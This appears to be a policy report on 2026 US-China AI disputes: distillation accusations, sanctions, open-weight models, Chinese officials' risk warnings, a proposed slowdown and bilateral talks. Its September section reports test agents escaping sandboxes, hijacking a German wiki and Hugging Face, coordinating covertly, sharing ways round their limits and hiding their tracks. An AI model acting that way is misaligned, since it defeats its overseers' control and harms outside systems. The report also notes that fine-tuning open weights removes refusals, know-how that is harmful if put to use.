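Distillation is cheap compared with training a frontier model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude (Defense One, 2026). If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the answers would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026) gives a price of $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, which would put the cost of the answers at about $320,000.

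A small amount of such data can still make a large difference late in training, when a developer is teaching a model how to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it trained smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems worked through by its R1 model. The smaller models became much better at mathematics.

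Detecting copying is difficult because an ordinary app with many users also sends millions of prompts. The 24,000 accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which would not look unusual for one busy customer. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more traffic than their price would suggest.

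Copiers respond by spreading their requests across different routes. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass prompts on to US models and conceal their origin, and software that switches routes when a developer blocks one. Each provider then sees only part of the traffic. Pooling their records would help, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that US developers share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors exchange.

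The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers so that those answers are less useful for training. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing it.

### Theft or a breach of contract?

The three agencies accept that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique". Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

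The clearest violation is breach of contract. The large US developers' terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its services. A Chinese company that uses Claude through a false account therefore breaks Anthropic's terms before it trains anything. But a breach of contract is not normally theft, and an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment in China.

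The accusation is harder to support under intellectual property law. US copyright protects work with a human author, which a model's answers generally lack. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps confidential, but a developer sells its model's answers to anyone who pays. A trade secret claim is stronger if a copier used false identities to extract reasoning that the developer had hidden. Suing would also be awkward for US developers, because they trained their own models on large amounts of text without the writers' permission and have defended this in court.

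The president can impose economic sanctions, and BIS can add a company to the Entity List, without proving theft in court. Just Security notes that both decisions rest on undisclosed evidence, some of it classified, so outsiders may never be able to check the case against a company.

### April: the White House memo

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told federal agencies in a memo on 23 April 2026 that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, based mainly in China, to distil American models. He named no companies and published none of the information. The detailed public allegations at that point came from US developers. OpenAI, for example, had told Congress in a letter that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models by new, disguised methods.

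The memo imposed no penalties. Kratsios promised to share information with US developers, help them work out defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also reportedly sent Beijing a formal message.

A House committee had gone further on 22 April by advancing a bill that would require the government to investigate such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. The bill would allow, but not require, the president to freeze the listed companies' US assets. Just Security supports leaving this decision to the president because Washington could then offer to hold back sanctions if the companies stopped. In April the bill still needed approval from the full House, the Senate and the president.

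Global Times cited a Chinese expert in a headline as saying that the memo stigmatised China's technical progress. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the dispute revealed deeper American unease about China's advances, especially its open-source models. Global Times and the centre do not speak for the government, but MOFCOM made a similar argument in July.

### July: the sanctions threat after Kimi K3

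Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It threatened US developers' sales as well as their lead because it was open-weight and close to the best American models. Four days later, Axios reported that the Trump administration was looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises the Axios report, the options included cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.

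On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but would examine whether foreign ones were "stealing from our great companies", and could sanction their makers if so. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) notes that such sanctions would be the first aimed directly at Chinese model makers.

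The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had been used to train K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had had time to use them.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) replied on 27 July with the fullest Chinese statement on the dispute, which Xinhua's Chinese website published as *商务部新闻发言人就美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson said the accusations had no basis in fact or law and called them typical "AI hegemonism". The ministry attributed Chinese companies' progress to long-term basic research, self-reliance and open cooperation.

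It also argued that Chinese and American frontier models had come out very close together, and that some Chinese models already led in certain abilities. The timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 supplied much of the data for K3's main training, which would have begun well before Fable 5 came out. But Moonshot could have used Fable 5 in the final stage of training, which is much shorter, or learned from older Claude models over a longer period. K3's strong results show that Moonshot can do more than copy, but they don't rule out some copying.

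The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none. Tao cited what is probably the best public example, a December 2025 Bloomberg report that Meta had used Alibaba's Qwen, among other models, to train a system of its own. The comparison is imperfect because Alibaba publishes Qwen for others to use and adapt, while Anthropic forbids Chinese companies to use Claude at all. Still, the example helps Beijing's argument that distillation is not in itself theft.

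MOFCOM also pointed to disagreement within the US, saying that nearly 200 US start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also opposed the sanctions push, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back*. The start-ups wanted cheap models and Huang wanted customers for chips, but both objections implied that sanctions would hurt American businesses as well as Chinese ones.

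Beijing ended the statement by warning that it would take "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests, but it did not specify the measures. In the same reply, it asked for more dialogue on AI, so it was trying to deter sanctions without closing off talks.

### September: six companies named

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory, which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as the US government's most detailed public account so far. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That wording does not amount to an accusation that Beijing ordered or organised the campaigns.

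The agencies listed the American models each company had allegedly used and the skills it was after. They said Moonshot had trained K3 on "significant" Fable 5 data, but they gave no amount. They also said MiniMax had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work and had tried to trick the tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.

Parts of the list are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before Anthropic had released any of the Claude models on the list. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. DeepSeek may have used some of the listed models for later updates to V3 and R1, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after the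 period the agencies give.

Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing almost any use. Training on its outputs would not be an offence, so the agencies seem to have mixed permitted distillation with the forbidden kind.

These faults do not clear the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each reported similar campaigns, and the agencies describe the methods in enough detail that they were probably working from real traffic. The agencies' largest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, has less support. Just Security had written earlier that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one developer, and the advisory added little evidence on that point. Billions of tokens from distillation could account for much of a model's final refinement, but could not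 replace the trillions of tokens in its main training or the designs that let Chinese developers train with fewer chips.

The agencies imposed no penalty and addressed their recommendations to US companies. China's reply was similarly mild. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on 9 September that she had not read the specific reports. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), she attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and said that two major AI countries should work together. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the ministry telling Washington to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". Neither article mentions a threat of countermeasures.

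The Chinese embassy in Washington instead defended distillation. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, called it a common practice among AI developers worldwide, including American ones, and accused Washington of politicising normal technical and commercial activity. Liu did not say whether the six companies had done it. MOFCOM's July statement did not quite deny that any Chinese company had distilled an American model either, but objected to the claim that they relied on doing so. The two positions are compatible if Chinese officials believe that their companies distil American models but that this explains little of their success.

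Bessent rejected the distinction at a House hearing in September. *美财长放话* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he called distillation a polite scientific word for stealing and said it gave the United States one way to push back against China.

### October: DeepSeek banned from civilian agencies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its ban on DeepSeek on 19 October, though Xinhua described it as covering AI from Chinese companies in general. The ban required most civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove its models and technology developed from them, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026). TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the underlying order dated from late July, so officials had decided on it within about two weeks of K3's release.

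The stated reason was security rather than copying. A later Energy Department notice, quoted by Tao, mentioned risks to supply chains and data, but DHS did not specify the threats. The risk to data is clear with DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' questions to servers in China. It is much smaller when an agency runs a downloaded model on its own computers, where the main concern is hidden flaws or biases. The order covered both uses. Removing everything developed from DeepSeek's models may be difficult because a product's maker may not disclose which model it started from.

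MOFCOM responded the next day with "strong dissatisfaction and resolute opposition". According to Xinhua, the ministry called the ban discriminatory, demanded that Washington revoke it, and said that Chinese AI companies obeyed the laws of the countries where they operated. The spokesperson also condemned recent US sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged "theft of trade secrets", without naming the companies. The ministry again promised "all necessary measures" and again asked Washington to use the two governments' AI dialogue.

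Beijing applied similar reasoning at home. It had already barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, and CAC had cited possible back doors in the H20 without publishing proof. Each government was keeping the other country's technology out of public systems because of risks it had not demonstrated.

The order probably did little direct commercial damage, since it left private American companies free to use DeepSeek. Microsoft offered R1 through its cloud service, and in October Amazon added Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its own, according to Tao. The greater danger for Chinese developers is that banks, hospitals and government contractors may treat the ban as a warning and avoid Chinese models too.

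### Why Beijing values open-weight models

Chinese models are gaining foreign users largely because they are good and cheap. DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) reported in July that many companies preferred Chinese models to stronger but more expensive American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

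Publishing the weights also helps Chinese developers reach foreign companies that would not send their data to a server in China, because those companies can run the model on their own machines or an American cloud. These users supply the chips, so a developer can gain customers abroad without using its own scarce compute to serve them. It earns less from each customer, though, since anyone may run the model without paying it.

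Free models help the government keep Xi's promises to developing countries. A ministry or start-up in Africa can download one without an American licence, adapt it to local languages and keep its copy whatever Washington later decides. Chinese companies gain the same independence from US services.

The House committee called open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent on its technology, and compared it with the spread of Huawei's cheap network equipment. Beijing has favoured open-source sharing since its 2017 plan, and in September Xi offered to lead an open-source community for BRICS countries. But developers also have commercial reasons to publish their models. The comparison with Huawei is only partly right, because a user can keep running a downloaded model without its maker's help, or replace it far more easily than a phone company can replace its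 masts. Dependence would come more from needing each new version and from software built around one developer's models.

### The risk of altered models, and possible curbs

The same freedom makes a published model hard to control. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train a model further on examples of it complying. This can remove most of the refusals using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The developer cannot see what the altered copy is used for, suspend the user's account or recall the model.

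American critics connect this with distillation. Just Security warns that a copied ability can lose the original developer's safeguards, then spread from one Chinese company to others and eventually to China's military. The House committee adds that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. Chinese officials also have reason to worry, since criminals could use an altered Chinese model to attack Chinese networks as easily as American ones. TC260, the standards committee, warned of this in 2025, before the July 2026 proposal to release models in tiers.

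Beijing does not seem to have turned these concerns into a general restriction on releasing weights. TC260's framework is voluntary, and the May opinions on AI agents deal with how companies use AI. Reports in September said only that curbs were under consideration. Chinese companies kept offering new models abroad that autumn, and in November the House committee still described open release as a strategy that Beijing was supporting with policy and money.

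A complete ban would undo much of what Beijing has gained from open models, so a narrower rule is more likely. Officials could require extra tests before a company publishes its strongest model, or let it publish only older models and offer the newest through an API. The second option would bring Chinese developers closer to the American approach and give them more to sell, but it would also let others distill their best models.

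## September 2026: official warnings about US models and the rejection of a slowdown

Until September, most of the evidence that Beijing feared American models came from unnamed sources and from Zhou Hongyi, the founder of a security company. Then the minister of state security named two of the models in a signed article, and four days later his ministry published a warning about AI agents linked to OpenAI. The weekend the minister's article appeared, the heads of three American AI companies spoke in favour of slower development, and Beijing responded by complaining about "fear-mongering".

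### The minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the internet regulator, the CAC. Caixin reprinted the opening, in which he called AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between great powers. He then listed six risks, which the financial news site JRJ carries in Chinese.

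Chen put political security first. He wrote that by June 2026 China had more than 500 million users of AI products and its models were handling over 140 trillion tokens a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user, more than most people could read in a day, so much of the traffic must come from software and agents. Chen worried that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and stir up conflict. He described this as a direct threat to China's political system and official ideology.

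Cyber attack and defence came second, and Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in this category. Espionage and leaks came third. He accused foreign intelligence agencies of using AI to search the web, mine data and build profiles, and blamed careless Chinese users for putting sensitive information into foreign AI products. He also criticised "lobster" agents, a Chinese nickname for the open-source tool OpenClaw and others like it, because outsiders could use them to take over a user's device.

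The fourth risk was technological monopoly, meaning that rich AI powers would keep technology from other countries. The fifth was the strain on social governance. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data could magnify existing prejudices, automated decisions made it hard to say who was responsible, and the law kept falling behind the technology. The last risk was in warfare, where Chen wrote that the side whose algorithms let it see, judge and strike more precisely would hold the initiative. He cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as an example of AI moving from a supporting role to a key one.

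Most of the six items on Chen's list concern what hostile or careless people do with AI, as one might expect from the head of an intelligence service. Loss of control is not on the list. Chen mentioned fully automated cyberattacks, but in those a state or a criminal is still using AI against someone else. Other Chinese officials gave loss of control much more prominence that month.

### Two models named, but no attack alleged

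Chen cited Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much faster to find software flaws and write malware, and was making both more useful as weapons. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in bulk, link them automatically into a route through a target's defences, and complete complex attacks. He saw a serious danger to China's critical information infrastructure, the systems that essential services depend on, because attackers now needed less skill and money.

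Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*), and he gave no example of an attack (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He warned about what the models could do, and he and Anthropic largely agreed about that.

Western governments had issued similar warnings. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. By mid-September, according to Martin, reports of vulnerabilities had reached record levels, but nobody had yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Defenders may have been finding and reporting the flaws first. Attackers may also have been saving flaws they had found for later use, which would not show up in the number of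 reports.

Chen left out China's own hacking. Beijing routinely denies conducting such operations, though Western governments and researchers have attributed many to it. A few days before his article, Anthropic published a report on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for vulnerabilities with little human help. The group found several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students can do this with a commercial model, Chen was right about falling costs, but some of the danger comes from within China.

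### Chip controls as an AI security risk

On technological monopoly, Chen accused "relevant countries" of exploiting their lead in theory, model design and compute. He wrote that they used national security as a pretext to draw up entity lists, restrict technology, monopolise industry standards and build closed-source systems. He said this kept other countries from importing advanced equipment and split the world's AI supply chains. He did not name the United States in this passage, but the description closely fits its Entity List and chip rules.

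US officials defend the chip controls as a response to the dangers of Chinese military AI, but Chen counted such controls among the dangers of AI. This fits the Party's broad idea of security, in which relying on a foreign supplier that could cut off supplies is a threat, much as a spy or a hacker is. Chen held this view before Mythos existed. In 2024, his *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* called for more technological self-reliance and better tools for countering sanctions.

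Nor was he the only official to classify the controls this way. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five AI risks at a press conference. The state broadcaster's report, 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), gives them in full:

| Place on the list | Wang Lihong, CAC (1 September) | Chen Yixin, MSS (13 September) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical weaknesses that are hard to eliminate | Political security |
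| 2 | Leaps in ability, including extreme loss of control | Cyber attack and defence |
| 3 | Agents with wide powers over a user's computer | Espionage and leaks |
| 4 | Misuse, false information and lost jobs | Technological monopoly |
| 5 | "Technological hegemony" | Social governance |
| 6 | | Warfare |

Wang also covered flaw-finding and loss of control in a single item. She said that several large technology companies had recently reported models getting out of control, with agents escaping their sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running software) during safety tests and attacking real systems outside. The CAC thus saw loss of control as something already happening at foreign companies.

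She used "hegemony" to mean export controls and other unilateral measures that create barriers in the supply chain. She also made two complaints that are not on Chen's list. She said certain countries publish false test reports to smear other countries' models, and use their dominance in training data to spread their own values. The complaint about test reports could complicate any joint work on safety, because two governments that compare test results have to trust each other's results.

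The chip controls seem to be an established part of Beijing's account of AI risk, since two security agencies made the same point about them within two weeks. That helps Beijing argue that a discussion of AI safety is incomplete if it leaves out chips. But this argument groups the controls with a quite different problem, a model escaping human control, which both countries would gain from preventing because it could hurt them both. Washington designed the chip controls to hold China back and believes it gains from them, so calling them a risk does not give it a shared interest in removing them.

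Chen's complaints about American models also conflict with each other. Anthropic kept Mythos closed partly because hackers could use it. Releasing it to everyone would address his objection to closed systems but make the cyberattacks he feared easier. China could ease both problems by building a comparable model of its own, as Zhou had demanded in June.

### Chen's remedies

Chen wanted China to speed up work on a national system for preventing and controlling AI security risks. Caixin's summary links this to the 15th Five-Year Plan, which calls for modernising the national security system. Chen also quoted Xi's instruction to improve AI regulation and keep the "initiative" in both developing and governing AI.

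*PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, by the translator Cowhig (2026), reports that Chen set out eight points of guidance from Xi before turning to the dangers. Officials were to treat AI as a strategic industry, mobilise resources from across the country, rely on Chinese technology and concentrate on applications. Innovation was to be the main driving force and security the "baseline requirement". Developers have to meet that minimum, but doing so need not mean building less capable models or building them later.

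Chen offered other countries access to AI. He called it an "international public good" and wanted developing countries to use it to close the gap with richer ones, Martin reports. This fits Beijing's support for open-weight models.

The CAC released a new version of its safety framework the day after Chen's article. It is still only guidance, but it focuses on agents and robots and treats loss of control as a core risk.

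### The agents that took over a German website

On 17 September the MSS published a security notice about an incident at a wiki for German programmers. According to the text in *Science and Technology Daily*, a group of agents linked to OpenAI "hijacked" the site in May and June 2026 while carrying out test tasks, turned it into an "underground forum" and posted more than 10,000 messages.

The ministry said the agents used names such as "OAI researcher no. 26" to recognise one another. They exchanged answers to the tests, ways round the limits on their environment, and advice on hiding their tracks, so a trick that one agent learned became available to all of them. When the site's administrators began deleting pages, some agents posted warnings, others made backup copies, and others directed the group to new addresses. The ministry thought other sites might miss this activity, partly because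 it did not look like an ordinary hacking attack.

It also accused OpenAI of a cover-up. It said the company had records of the agents' strange behaviour within weeks but did not promptly publish the details or warn anyone, and that this led to a similar incident on another foreign platform a few months later.

The notice cites no source for any of this, but the behaviour it describes is believable. In July, according to China News Service, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face is probably the second platform that the ministry had in mind. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the July break-in, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned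 message board.

The charge of late disclosure is harder to judge. OpenAI's July admission concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and does not establish when the company learned about the wiki, and the ministry gave no date either. The ministry's claim that OpenAI's silence caused the second incident is also doubtful. An early warning might have helped Hugging Face watch for such agents, but OpenAI ran the tests and, by the ministry's own account, already had the records, so its failure to fix the problem probably mattered more than its silence.

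The ministry advised ordinary users to set firm limits on what an agent may do, avoid giving it free use of their accounts, and stop it and keep the evidence if it misbehaves. The notice also warned more broadly that the gap between technical progress and safety barriers was quietly widening. Five days earlier, an American executive had argued for a slowdown on much the same grounds.

### The call to slow down

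Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September (Amodei, 2026), arguing that developers must increase models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that developers might soon be unable to understand or control the results.

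Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, though they did little damage. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved the same way could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

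He proposed three steps, without asking anyone to stop training models. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with almost the same access as employees, so that others could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

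Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told his staff that the company was considering slower development. OpenAI had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. Both men committed to less than Amodei had, since Musk had only endorsed an essay and Altman had only said that a slowdown was under consideration. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) nevertheless reported that all three had called on AI companies to slow down.

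### Amodei's terms for China and Beijing's reply

ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Amodei as saying that a worldwide slowdown "will require cooperation with China". He also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, so he called for Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He argued that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead.

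Beijing had reason to connect this with Anthropic's earlier lobbying. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei held to this position in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed seeking safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

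On 14 September, a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the essay. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance and served no one's interest. He called AI important to the wellbeing of all humanity and asked everyone to promote its "open and inclusive development".

Guo rejected a slowdown only by implication. He objected to how Amodei had described China and spoke of promoting AI rather than restraining it, but he did not mention a slowdown. A blunter editorial in *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of measures to contain China. The editorial was unofficial, but its complaint is probably close to what Guo meant by "confrontation".

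Chen's article appeared a day after Amodei's essay and a day before the CAC's annual cybersecurity week opened. The timing invited speculation that the article was also a reply to Amodei, but InternetUA found no sign of coordination. The article fits better with the CAC's preparations for the cybersecurity week.

### Warning of loss of control without slowing down

Chinese leaders say that safety and speed support each other. In July Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A Xinhua commentary said that making AI trustworthy did not mean shackling it, because firm safety limits would help it develop well. On this view, a government can reduce the danger by supervising how companies build and use AI, without needing to limit how quickly models improve.

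Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, set out what this would involve in the *People's Daily* on 1 December. He wants safety requirements at every stage of a system's life, from collecting the data to retiring the model. Officials would watch high-risk systems closely, and operators would keep records for auditors and have people ready to step in. Low-risk systems would face lighter rules. Zhang also wants countries to share information about risks and cooperate on tests and emergencies, as long as China protects its own security and development interests.

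He says that safety measures should advance in step with the technology, and he proposes research to bring that about. He does not ask anyone to slow down or say what should happen if safety measures fall behind, as Amodei believes they have. The MSS seemed to agree with Amodei when it wrote of a widening gap. Safety researchers could close such a gap by working faster, or developers could give them more time by improving models' capabilities more slowly. Beijing has argued for faster safety work but has not explained why that would be enough.

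Some Chinese research makes the problem look harder. At a forum in Beijing in July, Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, said that his team had catalogued 176 patterns of bad human behaviour and that current large models had displayed fewer than 30 of them, so many dangers might not yet have appeared. The count does not show that models will display the rest. But if Zeng is right, testers are looking for problems they have not seen before, which is slow work. Zeng proposed giving models something like self-awareness and empathy, so that they could make moral judgements, and combining this with outside supervision. Researchers do not know how to do that reliably, and may not learn how before the next few generations of models arrive.

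Chen Xiaoping, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, put more weight on how people use AI. He said that generative models are opaque, and that once agents act on their outputs, accidents become routine and blame becomes hard to assign. He wanted each kind of AI to meet technical standards suited to its job, with a person checking the results where necessary. Such rules would work well for a hospital or a factory, but they would do less about agents that escape during a developer's own tests, before there is any product to regulate.

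Both scholars spoke before the September essay, so neither was responding to it. But their remarks show that Chinese experts can take the risks seriously without concluding that development should slow.

The two sides also agree on more than their exchange of insults suggests. Amodei regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and like Zhang, he wants powerful systems tested before companies release them. They differ mainly over whether governments should limit the speed of progress itself, and whether China should have to accept such limits while the chip controls stay in place.

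Epoch AI has found that Chinese models trail American ones by roughly seven months on average. If both countries halved their pace, Chinese developers would need 14 months to reach the point where American ones are today. If only American companies slowed down, China would catch up sooner, which gives Americans who favour a slowdown a reason to want chip controls as well. To Beijing, a slowdown combined with chip controls looks like an agreement to stay behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a US think tank, asked what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while Washington was restricting China's access to frontier compute.

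Amodei's argument also has American critics. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries. The same question applies to China. Self-reliance protects China from dependence on foreign suppliers and perhaps from foreign back doors, but running on Huawei chips would not make a Chinese model any safer if it escaped its developer's control.

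Beijing can warn of loss of control and reject Amodei's terms without contradicting itself. Its silence about any slowdown is harder to reconcile with those warnings. Guo could have offered to discuss limits on frontier development if they applied equally to both countries and came with relief from the chip controls, but his published reply included no such offer.

Beijing had not received an official offer either. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." Beijing was rejecting a private company's proposal, which Trump did not support, so its reply is weak evidence of how it would respond to a proposal from Washington.

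## May to October 2026: what Beijing sought in AI talks with Washington

In May 2026 the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI, which gave Beijing a direct way to tell Washington what it wanted. In September they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Over these months Chinese officials asked for some things in public, and unnamed sources described other aims that the officials did not mention.

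### The agreement in May

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May, and the Americans were the first to describe what the two had agreed on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Non-state actors are criminals, terrorists and other groups acting without a government's backing.

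On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that there would be talks, as Bessent had said, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026). Bessent had described the talks as a way to keep dangerous models away from third parties. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the "two leading AI powers" needed to work together to develop AI and improve its governance. He described a partnership between equals and did not mention the protocol.

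Four months passed before the talks took place. In a 3 September article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) found it remarkable that the two countries had held no official AI dialogue for more than two years, since their meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Reuters reported in July that the US and China would meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, to discuss the risks of frontier models and their tensions over AI (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda too, which would have let Washington raise its accusations about distillation.

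Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference in July. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Trump had agreed to the talks two months earlier.

### Trade negotiators take up AI

The first session took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent led the American side. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also attended. All three were there mainly to negotiate trade. In Geneva, a diplomat had led the Chinese delegation, and officials from the White House and the State Department had led the American one.

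He Lifeng, a Politburo member who ran the NDRC until 2023, far outranks the diplomat Beijing sent to Geneva. He can probably make commitments that a foreign ministry official would have to refer to superiors. But neither He nor Bessent is an AI specialist, and neither government has publicly named a permanent head for the dialogue. Bessent has been its main American spokesman and announced its launch in November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

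Combining AI with trade makes bargaining easier, because when the same two people handle tariffs, rare earths and AI, each can offer concessions on one in return for concessions on another. This suits Beijing, since much of its complaint about American AI policy concerns chips. US officials had refused to negotiate over technology controls in Geneva, but Bessent had been willing to bargain with the H20 chip in 2025.

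The arrangement also makes any work on safety vulnerable to disputes over other issues. China could suspend the AI dialogue after a new tariff or chip rule, as it suspended arms control talks over Taiwan in 2024. The two governments would then lose contact on AI when trust between them was especially low.

Beijing said very little about AI after the New York session. The official Chinese account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in one sentence at the end of a statement about trade. Bessent told reporters much more, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). He said that the dialogue now existed, that it might meet again in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could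 threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work.

### What an alert system would have to settle

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, told Lim and Kok that this could become the first US-Chinese mechanism specifically for AI crises. He said it would need named contact points, a way of classifying incidents and procedures for emergencies. In his view, the two governments would only have to accept that they share some weaknesses, and would not need to trust each other first.

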